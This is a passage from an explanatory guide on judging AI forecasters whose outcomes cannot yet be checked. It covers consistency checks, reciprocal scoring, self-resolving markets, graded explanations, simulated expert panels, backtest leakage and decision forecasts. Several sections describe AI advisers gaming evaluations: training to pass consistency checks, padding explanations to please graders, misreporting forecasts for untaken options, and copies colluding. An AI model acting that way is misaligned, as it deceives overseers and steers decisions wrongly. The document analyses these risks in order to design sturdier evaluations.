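|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught first, ministry acts in time | −60 | +50 | +20 | +10 cents |
| Caught first, ministry too slow | +40 | −50 | +20 | +10 cents |
| Not caught first | +40 | 0 | −30 | +10 cents |

An AI system contradicts itself if it gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 50% chance. If it paid 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar when the event happens, and 50 cents for one that returns a dollar when it doesn't, it would lose ten cents either way. In 2023, Lukas Fluri and colleagues proposed looking for such contradictions when people can't check an AI system's answers. They found that GPT-4 contradicted itself even on pairs as simple as an event and its opposite.

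Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the sure loss into a measure. It is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against a set of related forecasts in a simulated market. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the measure is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The measure is zero when p and q add up to 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give 0.010, the level at which the researchers count a check as failed. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they give 0.057 because the measure is more sensitive to errors near 0% or 100%.

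The researchers applied ten such checks to forecasters built on eight language models from 2024, using questions whose outcomes the models could not have seen in training. They then calculated how closely the size of the violations tracked the Brier scores. A positive correlation in this table means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
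|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities, as in the bets above | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two events and "at least one of them" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| For comparison: errors on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The check that the system failed in the example was the best predictor of accuracy. But these correlations come from only about a dozen forecasters, several of them the same model with different instructions. With twelve forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.8. The 0.92 correlation is also the highest of many, so it is probably partly due to luck. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

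In a more direct test, they also adjusted forecasts from GPT-4o-mini to remove contradictions that a bettor could exploit. The adjusted forecasts did better on the targeted checks but showed no reliable gain in accuracy or on the other checks. A supplier could therefore make consistency checks useless as a sign of accuracy by training a system to pass them. Answering 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks.

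A perfectly consistent forecaster can also be wrong. The critics who average pandemic losses over forty years could use their average to derive a set of probabilities that passes every consistency check, and the memo's author could do the same from the opposite view.

The checks are more useful for finding faults. When the official sees 0.4 where there should be 0.3, she knows at least one of the three numbers is wrong and can ask about them before she relies on any, however distant the outcome is. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from 900 questions about events up to 2028.

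### Predicting what other good forecasters will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, proposes dividing forecasters with strong track records into two teams that can't communicate. The organiser pays each forecaster according to how close her forecasts are to the other team's median. Unlike the official's panel of careful judges, the other team gets no extra time to study the question, so scores are available as soon as both teams have answered. The idea is that if a forecaster expects the other team to be competent and careful, her best guess at its median is her best guess at the truth.

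Rewarding forecasters for giving matching answers depends on everyone making an effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, or all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by being the only one to change their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group always does the serious work, they can no longer expect to win with a lazy answer.

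Forecasters could still collude, or shift their answers towards a bias they expect in the other team. They might also ignore something they know because the other team probably doesn't know it. Large teams reduce this last problem. If each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all fifty miss it is about 0.5%.

In the first of two studies, the researchers asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. They randomly split people into three groups. One competed to get closest to the real outcomes, one competed to get closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and one entered a prize lottery that ignored accuracy. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the superforecaster group and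 −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the scores were −0.61, −0.51 and −0.32, and the superforecaster group did significantly worse than the outcome group (p = 0.03) but still better than the lottery group.

So predicting a good panel's forecasts instead of the outcomes led to little or no loss of accuracy. However, the superforecasters on the panel were competing to predict the real outcomes, which means the study does not show what happens when two groups have only each other's forecasts to predict.

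The second study came closer to that. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies, such as a national mask mandate. The two teams ranked the policies similarly (a correlation of 0.83). Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the most effective single policy.

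The forecasters also predicted how many people would die if policy did not change suddenly, and people could later compare these predictions with official figures. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021, they forecast about 110,000, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. The teams agreed closely on the policies but still made a large error in predicting the number of deaths.

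In the later report *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues call this kind of measure a "silver standard". They suggest pairing every slow question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get some feedback within days. But they would trust such measures only where there is statistical evidence that the measures help, for example by predicting observable outcomes.

### Markets that settle themselves

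A prediction market usually pays traders once the outcome is known. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that does not need an outcome. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with her private information, and states a new probability. After each forecast, a random draw decides whether the market closes. When it does, the organiser uses the last forecast in place of the outcome and pays earlier traders for moving the market towards that forecast.

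If a trader changes the forecast from p to q and the final forecast is r, she receives

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose she raises the forecast from 50% to 70%. If the market closes at 80%, she gains 0.17, and if it closes at 40%, she loses 0.17.

A trader might try to mislead later traders, because they see her forecast. Two confident forecasts that roughly agree pay better than two hesitant ones that agree exactly. She might therefore exaggerate to make the next trader more certain, if that trader were sure to set the final forecast.

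To prevent this, the organiser pays a flat fee to the last few traders, say five, and scores only the earlier ones. At least five people then add their own information after each scored trader's forecast, which dilutes any false impression she created. More people are needed if each knows less. Because the closing time is random, no trader knows in advance whether she will be among the last five. With a 4% chance of closing after each forecast, the market averages 25 traders, and each has a 0.96⁵ ≈ 82% chance of being scored.

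Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a trader cannot expect to gain by lying if all the others are honest and enough of them trade between her and the market's close. If everybody repeats the same forecast, nobody moves the market and the scored traders earn nothing. Another stable arrangement, which the researchers consider less plausible, is for everybody to swap yes and no.

The proof needs strong assumptions. All traders must start with the same beliefs, update them perfectly by Bayes' rule, and know that the others do too. Each must have some minimum amount of useful information. Given the true answer, what one trader knows must be independent of what the others know. Ordinary prediction markets need most of these assumptions for their own guarantees, but the real outcome can correct them when the assumptions fail. Srinivasan and colleagues offer only theory and call for experiments.

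### When forecasters share an error

Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to satisfy with AI systems. Suppose five copies of a system trade in such a market, and all of them rely on the same report, which is right 70% of the time. If each treats the others' views as independent evidence, the odds rise from even to (0.7/0.3)⁵, about 69 to 1, and the forecast reaches 98.6%. It should be 70%, because there is only one report. If the market closes at 98.6%, it rewards the copies that pushed the forecast up, even when the report is wrong. Under reciprocal scoring, two teams of copies would predict each other's forecasts almost perfectly, so they would score very well even when they shared a mistake.

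Lorenz and Fritz provide some evidence that giving one model different roles does little to make its forecasts independent. They assigned language models roles on a panel, such as malware engineer and compliance officer, and asked them questions about ransomware. Estimates from the same model in different roles differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from different models in the same role differed by 4.8 points. After the panellists read a summary of each other's reasons, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models shrank only to 4.4.

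Using models from different companies is better, but they may still share errors. Lorenz and Fritz asked a GPT-5.1 panel and a Claude Opus 4.1 panel how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level by 2050 under strong warming. The median was about 65 millimetres for both panels and 120 for human specialists. The models would have scored well for predicting each other, but nobody yet knows whether they or the specialists are closer to the truth.

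### Grading the explanation

The ministry might also judge the system by its reasoning. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* tests whether the explanations people give for their forecasts predict how accurate the forecasts are. The researchers defined sixty features of reasoning. For instance, they expected forecasts to be more accurate when the explanation drew on statistics about similar past cases, and less accurate when it oversimplified a complex situation. A language model, usually GPT-4o, rated each explanation for each feature on a three-point scale, and a statistical model combined the ratings into one score.

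The first three of the study's four parts use explanations from a geopolitical forecasting tournament held between 2011 and 2015, and the first part uses 55,463 of them. The fourth part applies the same scoring to a separate dataset. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts and with forecasters' accuracy over many questions.

| Part | Score | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
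|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language-model ratings | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 1 | Older text-analysis methods | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| 3 | Language-model ratings | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Language-model ratings, new dataset | 0.16 | 0.46 |

The second part compared the ratings with other signs of skill, including each forecaster's accuracy the year before. The ratings best predicted the accuracy of a single forecast, but past accuracy better predicted who would forecast well overall. This suggests that ratings can help when an adviser has no track record, but that a track record is better when there is one.

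A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy between single forecasts, so the official could infer very little about the sewage memo from a good grade. A correlation of 0.51 accounts for about 26% of the variation between forecasters. The ratings were also better at picking out poor forecasters than at identifying the best.

Human readers gave longer explanations much higher ratings, although length had essentially no relation to the accuracy of a single forecast. In the new dataset, however, human ratings of helpfulness predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as the language model's ratings did. The researchers collected that dataset after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model could not have graded explanations by remembering how events turned out.

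The tournament's forecasters did not know that a language model would grade their explanations a decade later, so a forecaster who mentioned a base rate had probably looked it up. An AI system that has learned what graders like could raise its grade by adding a base rate and a paragraph of doubts, without making its forecast any more accurate. Greenblatt found that write-ups sometimes persuaded the AI reviewers, which is a reason to take this risk seriously.

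Before relying on such grades, the official should check that they still correlate with accuracy in the system's own resolved forecasts. Even if they do, a poor grade would be stronger reason to distrust a memo than a good grade would be to trust it, because a system can learn to earn good grades.

### Simulated expert panels

In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts estimate quantities that nobody can measure. Each expert gives estimates and reasons separately, reads an anonymous summary of the group's views, and then revises their estimates. A study typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz have language models do every step, including writing the summaries.

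The researchers tested the panels on related quantities that people have measured, such as the success rates on hacking tests described earlier. For the two most advanced models, the estimates correlated with the true success rates at 0.91 to 0.98. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tests, the correlation fell to about −0.2 on one test and −0.4 on another, so the panels were using information about the agents, not just continuing a pattern in the numbers.

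This comparison used only one round of estimates, so it provides evidence about the models' estimates but little about whether revising them helps. The panellists were also overconfident, as their stated ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. Later rounds narrowed the differences between panellists further, so close agreement at the end is a poor sign of certainty.

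Lorenz and Fritz compared the panels with human experts on quantities without a known answer. In a study of malware development, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5 percentage points on average. But a second human panel differed from the first by 16.6 points, so agreement with one human panel is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

The AI panellists' written reasons helped the researchers find a mistake. Human experts in another study had estimated how much ransomware victims pay. The briefing gave 30% as the share of victims who pay and $550,000 as the amount they pay. Most of the AI panellists started from the product of these figures, $165,000, even though the question was only about victims who pay. After the researchers reworded the question, most of the gap between the GPT-5.1 panel and the human experts disappeared.

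The official could do the same by asking a panel how often the laboratory will detect a known virus in deliberately contaminated samples, then comparing the panel's answers with the results. If they match, she has some reason to take the panel's estimate for an unknown pathogen seriously. But the AI and human panels generally agreed best near known figures, and an unknown pathogen is far from those.

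### What each method takes for granted

The methods appear here in order, from the one that assumes least to the one that assumes most:

| Method | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Consistency checks | The questions really are related in the way the check requires. |
| Simulated panels tested on measured quantities | Accuracy on measured quantities carries over to unmeasured ones. |
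| Grading explanations | Good reasoning on paper still goes with accuracy when the writer knows what the grader wants. |
| Reciprocal scoring | The other team is accurate, makes an effort and doesn't share the forecaster's errors. |
| Self-resolving markets | Traders start with the same beliefs, reason perfectly, have independent information and expect each other to be honest. |

Consistency checks rank first only for finding faults. Anyone who treats consistency as a sign of accuracy must also assume that a pattern among a dozen forecasters built on 2024 models still holds. Grading explanations would rank last if the supplier had trained its system on the same grader, because the grade could then improve without any change in the forecasts.

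The official can run the consistency checks this afternoon and ask the system to explain any contradictions. Before giving the other methods much weight, she should test whether they pick out the more accurate answers on questions with known outcomes. Using past events for this is much faster than waiting for new ones.

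## Testing an adviser on past cases

The official needs about 440 resolved questions to detect a modest difference between two systems, and waiting for that many could take years. A backtest could give her the scores in an afternoon. In a backtest, the adviser forecasts past events as if their outcomes were still unknown.

### How a backtest works

Suppose it is October 2026 and the system's training data ends in January. The official picks a date in between, say 1 May, and gives the system only documents that were public by then. She asks how likely a neighbouring country is to report more than 500 measles cases by the end of August. She already has the August figures, so she can score the answer at once.

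The system doesn't remember its earlier attempts, so she can also ask it the same question many times, perhaps twenty, to see how much its answers vary. She could then remove one report from the file and see whether the forecast changes. A human expert would remember the first answer, and one who lived through that summer couldn't forget the outcome.

Testing an adviser on past cases depends on keeping the outcome from the system. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) catalogue the ways backtests fail to do this. They say that leakage could have inflated published results, but they don't claim to have proved that it inflated any.

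### Search results from the future

Most AI forecasters search the web, and a tester can limit the search to pages from before a certain date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with COVID-19. Even if every page really is old, today's search engine may rank them using what people have learned since.

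*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured this leakage on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions with Google's date filter on, and for 55% with DuckDuckGo's.

Some of the pages had changed since publication. A missile database from 2017, for example, listed launches up to 2023. Others were old articles with new headlines in the sidebar. A page could also reveal the answer by omission. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war.

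On 93 questions with such a giveaway page, a language model had a Brier score of 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read pages with strong hints or the answer itself. With no pages at all it scored 0.244, so nearly all of its apparent skill came from the leaks. (The same model also decided which pages leaked, though its labels mostly agreed with those of human checkers.)

### What the model already knows

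A model may have learned the outcome of a past case in training. Developers publish a cut-off date for each model's knowledge as a guide for users, but they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later.

Paleka and colleagues give an example with GPT-4o, whose official cut-off was October 2023. It normally answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When they told it that its cut-off was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November. Newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October and the model could have guessed the day, so the answer doesn't prove that it was trained on data from after October. They don't estimate how common the problem is.

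Testers can leave a gap of a few months after a model's stated training cut-off, or use only events after its release. Either choice shortens the period available for testing. Developers now release models sooner after the cut-off and replace them faster, so a tester may have only a few months of events to ask about and no long-range questions.

### Questions that give away their answers

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a tester puts the same question to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the model knows that the tester already has the answer, it can deduce that she died before reaching that age, without knowing anything about her health.

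Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this flaw. A tester can avoid it by using only questions whose possible answers could all have been confirmed by now.

Writing questions from old news reports causes a related problem, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so a forecaster can guess from the question alone that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this dataset and gave it no news. It still chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

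### Forecasts copied from people

Many test questions come from betting sites, where people may have posted forecasts for years. For example, people began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI system would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that has read those odds can match human forecasters by repeating the odds.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* doesn't measure how often models do this, but a later experiment shows how much seeing the odds can help. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) showed Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the current market price and let it trade. Its Brier score improved by 0.018, which closed most of the gap between its score and the market's. Testers can hide the prices, or show them to every system and score each one only on how much it improves on them.

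### Saving the search results in advance

The ForecastGym benchmark deals with leaky search by saving search results while the questions are still open. On 14 September 2026, Tao and colleagues chose 150 questions from the betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi, all due to close within two weeks. Every two days, they queried four commercial search services and stored the results. After the outcomes were known, they showed each model the stored results in order, hiding any that gave the market's price. All four models in the main comparison had come out before the questions opened.

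To test the effect of searching afterwards, Tao and colleagues also reran searches for 60 settled questions with the date filters on. The results from one service, Exa, came close to stating the outcome for 92% of the questions. Gemini scored 0.080 with those results and 0.224 with the results that another service had returned live.

With the stored evidence, the four models scored between 0.217 and 0.244 on their last forecasts before the event, and the market scored 0.176. Switching the search service changed Gemini's score by up to 0.043, which is more than the difference between the best and worst models. If an official backtests two systems with different search tools, any difference in their scores may therefore come from the tools.

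Tao and colleagues also used the stored results to ask Gemini the same questions with its memory kept or wiped. When it kept notes from one forecast to the next, it changed its probability by 4.5 percentage points on average. Without memory, it changed its probability by 8.4 points on average and moved in the same direction as the market only half the time. The notes made its forecasts much steadier but only slightly more accurate.

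### Rebuilding the past from an archive

A benchmark like ForecastGym can't go back to a date before someone started saving results. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) presents FABench, which uses an archive to reconstruct the information available on a past date. Its first release has 287 questions, posed as of 1 July 2026, on subjects from central bank decisions to film openings. The archive holds about 20 million news pages that a web crawler saved before that date, along with old versions of 684 Wikipedia articles.

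The models can also search the live web, but a separate language model checks each page first and withholds it if it contains later information or its timing is unclear. This second model is given neither the question nor the answer. If it had the answer, it might withhold a legitimate forecast just because the forecast turned out to be right.

Searching improved the scores of all eight models that Wang and colleagues tested with it. GPT-6 Astra's results, which they report on the Brier Index, correspond to Brier scores of about 0.209 without search, 0.180 with the archive alone and 0.173 with both the archive and web search. On average across the models, the archive alone gave about four fifths of the full improvement. Pages saved before July can't contain August's news, so any leaks through the web search can account for at most a small part of the gain.

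Search didn't help when industry forecasts were also wrong. The models gave a 72% to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. Industry forecasts were well above that figure, but the film earned $43.1 million. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a forecast of 50%, with or without search.

FABench has 54 questions that match a Polymarket bet, and on those the leading models did about as well as the market. This seems to conflict with ForecastGym, where every model trailed. The difference may arise because FABench's models chose their own searches, while ForecastGym's models read a fixed selection. Where their models fell furthest short, Tao and colleagues attribute nearly three times as much of the shortfall to missing information as to misreading. FABench's markets may also have been easier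 to match, since half of the 33 questions Wang and colleagues took directly from Polymarket had attracted less than about $10,000 in bets.

FABench has some of the problems that Paleka and colleagues describe. Its question writers could see the outcomes of some questions. The stated cut-off of Claude Opus 5.5 is June 2026, which leaves almost no gap before 1 July. Opus 5.5 was also the most accurate model without search, which could reflect slightly later knowledge as well as better judgement. Wang and colleagues see no sign that any model knew the outcomes, since even Opus 5.5 scored only modestly better than a constant forecast of 50%.

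A backtest that uses a single date can also reward a lucky guess, because many of its questions may depend on the same event. If the date is in September 2024, for example, many may depend on who wins the American presidential election. A system that treats one candidate's victory as certain then has a roughly even chance of beating an honest forecaster on those questions overall. The official should therefore repeat the test at dates that precede different big events.

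### Models that have read nothing recent

Neither benchmark can test a forecast fifty years ahead. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment as removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and having it forecast them. Telling a current model to pretend it is 1930 is not an adequate substitute. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly relevant to the question.

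The alternative is to train a model from scratch on old text. Such a model could forecast 1935, 1950 and 1980, and a tester could score all the answers today and see how quickly accuracy falls with distance. Several groups have built models of this kind:

| Model | Latest text | Size (parameters) | Text available for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
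| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Kimi K3, one of the models Wang and colleagues tested, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as Talkie. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) also lists smaller model families with recent cut-offs, such as ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

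The models trained on old text are weak, partly because so little of that text exists in digital form. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several of them in *A Language Model from 1913*, using multiple-choice science questions, most with four options. On the harder set, TypewriterLM got 28% right and Talkie 36%, while a modern model smaller than either got 52%. Unfamiliar modern wording and subjects may explain some of that gap. But Talkie also scored only 20 to 23 on knowledge in *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, while two large modern models scored 94 to 98.

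Talkie's description of 2026 is a further reason for caution. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie predicted steamships would link London and New York in ten days, though liners in 1930 were already much faster. Talkie also rated a second world war unlikely. That answer alone is weak evidence about its skill, since a good forecaster in 1930 might have given the same one.

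Old text can also leak later information. Scanned books carry modern library stamps and catalogue notes, and Luo and colleagues report that Talkie correctly named the American president of 1936. Teaching a model trained on old text to hold a conversation can leak more, because developers usually use modern examples or a modern model as judge. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted only training answers whose words, apart from a short list like "the" and "this", came from a passage written before 1913.

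They then checked the cut-off by measuring the probability each model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The old models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cut-offs, while a modern model's probabilities stayed fairly level. Talkie's developers ran a similar test. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes them as finding that probabilities fell most for events of the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off. The developers plan to measure how much forecasts worsen for events further in the future and improve with model size.

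Larger models may make such tests more informative. *Introducing talkie* estimates that its developers could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But the Second World War would affect the answers to most questions about the decades after 1930, so hundreds of questions would amount to far fewer independent tests. The results would also be for a much weaker model than the one advising the ministry.

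### Giving the system an old decision

The official wants to test recommendations as well as forecasts. She could give the system the file as it stood before a past decision, ask it what to do, and grade the answer.

The American swine flu scare of 1976 is a tempting test case. After a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of the virus, the government set out to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and officials halted the programme that December after some recipients developed a paralysing nerve disorder. Officials had also considered stockpiling the vaccine until the virus spread, which looks much wiser now.

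But that outcome is only one draw from what could have happened. Suppose the file supported a 10% chance of a pandemic, and that at 10% vaccinating everybody was the better choice. An adviser who recommended it would look wrong in nine such cases out of ten, and one who always said "wait" would look right in nine. (Nobody saw what the rejected option would have led to, either.)

The official would therefore need many cases. Suppose a good adviser's recommendations turn out well 60% of the time and choosing by coin toss works 50% of the time. She would need about 190 independent decisions to have an 80% chance of telling the adviser from the coin toss.

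Trading decisions are among the easier ones to grade, because the payoff of either side of a bet is known afterwards. Tao and colleagues used a simple rule that bet a dollar whenever a model's forecast differed enough from the market price. With GPT-5.6 Terra's forecasts, 231 such bets held to the end lost 5.7 cents per dollar. The 95% interval ran from a loss of 29 cents to a gain of 19, so even 231 bets were too few to show whether the strategy makes or loses money on average, and a ministry will rarely have that many comparable decisions.

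She can learn more from each case by asking for forecasts along with the recommendation. In 1976, an adviser could have given probabilities that the virus would be found outside Fort Dix by June, or that insurers would agree to cover the vaccine's manufacturers. The insurers refused, and Congress had to step in. Such forecasts are easier to score than the decision, although several from one case may depend on the same few events.

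### Graders who know how it ended

A grader could instead grade the reasoning by asking whether the recommendation was sensible given the file. But people who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was. A grader who knows that no pandemic came will probably praise a memo that doubted one would come.

The official could change the names and dates, then tell half her graders that the pandemic came and half that it didn't. If the first group gives a memo recommending mass vaccination 7 out of 10 and the second gives it 4, the three-point gap comes from the supposed outcome, since both groups read the same memo. For the actual grades, she should use people who know of no outcome and have them write down what a good answer must contain before they read any answers. Using a language model as the grader wouldn't remove this bias for a famous case, because its training data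 probably includes the outcome.

Luo and colleagues point out that modern models have already been trained on accounts of the events a historian might want to test them on, so what looks like foresight may be memory. Changing the names may not prevent this when the facts are distinctive enough to identify the case.

One check is to change a fact that should affect the advice. For example, in a second version of the file, the virus has already appeared in three other cities. A system that reasons from the file should become more likely to recommend vaccination, while one that relies on what it memorized about 1976 may still recommend waiting. A system that passes this check may still have relied partly on memory.

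Famous cases are also an unrepresentative sample. People write about decisions that went badly wrong, so a system could do well on them by recommending the opposite of whatever the leaders did. As with the body in the Detroit trash can, the choice of case gives away the answer.

Using the ministry's own unpublished files avoids much of this. The official could draw thirty old decisions at random, including the dull ones, and have a clerk remove everything written after the decision date. The system's training data can't include the files, though it may cover the larger events around them. It is least likely to cover the outcomes of small decisions, such as which laboratory supplier to hire or which clinic to close, but those decisions have little in common with preparing for a pandemic worse than any on record.

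## Advice that changes the outcome and paths not taken

An old file records what happened after the ministry hired one laboratory, but not what would have happened with the other. When the system forecasts the results of a decision the ministry hasn't made yet, the official can likewise score only the forecast for the option the ministry picks, and the forecasts may have influenced that choice.

### When the better option has the worse forecast

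Suppose the official asks how likely a severe epidemic is if the ministry builds the sewage network. The system could give a conditional forecast, which is the chance of an epidemic in cases where the ministry builds, whatever led it to do so. Or it could give a causal forecast, which is the chance if somebody imposed the decision under the same circumstances. She needs the causal forecast to choose, but events will only resolve the conditional one.

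The two can point in opposite directions. Imagine 100 countries like hers. A dangerous virus is already spreading near 20 of them, and most of those hurry to build a network. The other 80 face no such threat, and most don't build one.

| Situation | Builds a network? | Countries | Chance of a severe epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus nearby | Yes | 18 | 30% |
| Virus nearby | No | 2 | 40% |
| Calm | Yes | 8 | 2% |
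| Calm | No | 72 | 4% |

The network lowers the risk in both situations. But the 26 countries that build one should expect 18 × 0.30 + 8 × 0.02 = 5.56 epidemics, a rate of 21%, while the 74 that don't should expect 3.68, a rate of 5%. These conditional forecasts are correct, but they make the network look very harmful. If all 100 countries built one, we should expect 7.6 epidemics, and if none did, 11.2. The causal forecasts are therefore 7.6% with the network and 11.2% without it.

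Language models give answers like this in practice. In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, an employee describes asking Claude Opus 5 how likely an AI accident causing over $1 billion in damage would be if the United States paused the training of advanced AI systems by law before the end of 2026, and how likely it would be otherwise. The model answered 62% with a pause and 8% without. It gave such a law only a 1.5% chance of passing, and reasoned that if one did pass, some shock had probably frightened politicians into it. That reasoning is sensible for the question asked, but a senator who read only the two numbers would conclude that a pause causes accidents.

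The official could fix the problem in the table by asking about threatened and calm countries separately. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute gave Astral Codex Ten a similar suggestion, which was to add background circumstances to the question one by one. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, far too many to ask people about, but an AI system could work through them all. At least one company tries a version of this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The official would still have to choose the right circumstances. If she left out the nearby virus, the error would remain. If she held fixed something the network changes, such as how early the ministry hears of an outbreak, she would hide part of the network's benefit.

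FutureSearch instead tells its forecaster to imagine being in the room with someone who is about to decide, and to forecast each option as a separate hypothetical. The company thinks this works when one specific person is deciding, supplies the relevant background, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A grant usually meets these conditions, but a law passed by a divided legislature doesn't, and the company admits it hasn't fixed the pause example. Its evidence is that the system's reasoning looks like a good human adviser's, but it published no test of whether the causal forecasts were accurate.

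### Lying about the option nobody will try

Suppose the official words her question correctly and the system interprets it correctly. She asks for the probability that each project will meet its target, commits to funding the more promising one, and scores the system only on that project. The system's internal estimates are a 60% chance of success for the network and 10% for the stockpile.

If the system reports those beliefs, the ministry builds the network and the system's expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it claims that the network has only a 5% chance, the ministry enlarges the stockpile and the expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, because a likely failure is easier to predict than a near toss-up. The false 5% is never scored because the ministry never builds the network, so the system's track record looks excellent even though its advice led the ministry to the worse project.

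In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option and the organiser cancels all bets on the options not taken. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out in 2010 that traders can profit by misreporting their beliefs to change the decision. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects the solar forecast honestly, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point.

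Better proper scores don't solve this, because the adviser gains by choosing which forecast the official will score.

### Drawing lots

Chen and colleagues show that rewarding honesty about every option requires giving every option some chance of being chosen. The official could choose the project the forecasts favour 95% of the time and the other project 5% of the time. She would then divide the score by the probability of the option she took, so a score would be multiplied by 20 (1/0.05) if she took the unlikely project and by about 1.05 if she took the favoured one.

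The weights cancel the effect of the lottery. The 5% option gets a score one time in twenty, but that score counts twenty times, so on average it contributes as much as if she always scored it. An honest system's expected total is now 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, whichever project is the favourite. The expected total for a system that claims 5% for the network is 0.63, which is worse.

Weighting the scores makes them noisier. A calibrated forecaster who always says 80% or 20% has a Brier score with a standard deviation of 0.24 per question. For an option the official takes 5% of the time, the weighted score has a standard deviation of 1.28, so she would need about 28 times as many decisions to measure the forecaster's average score with the same precision. Over twenty decisions, there is also a 36% chance that she never takes the unlikely option.

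She must also carry out whichever project the lottery picks. If she would draw again whenever the worse one came up, the system could lie about that project without penalty.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes avoiding the lottery through competition. The official asks two or more advisers and scores them by a zero-sum rule, under which one adviser's gain is another's loss. She then takes the option that receives the most favourable forecast from any of them. An adviser no longer gains by steering her towards an easy question, because its rival finds the question just as easy. The paper proves that in equilibrium, where no adviser can gain by changing only its own report, she gets the option she would want. However, two copies of one system could still mislead her together if both cared more about which project wins than about their scores.

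### Paying for the recommendation

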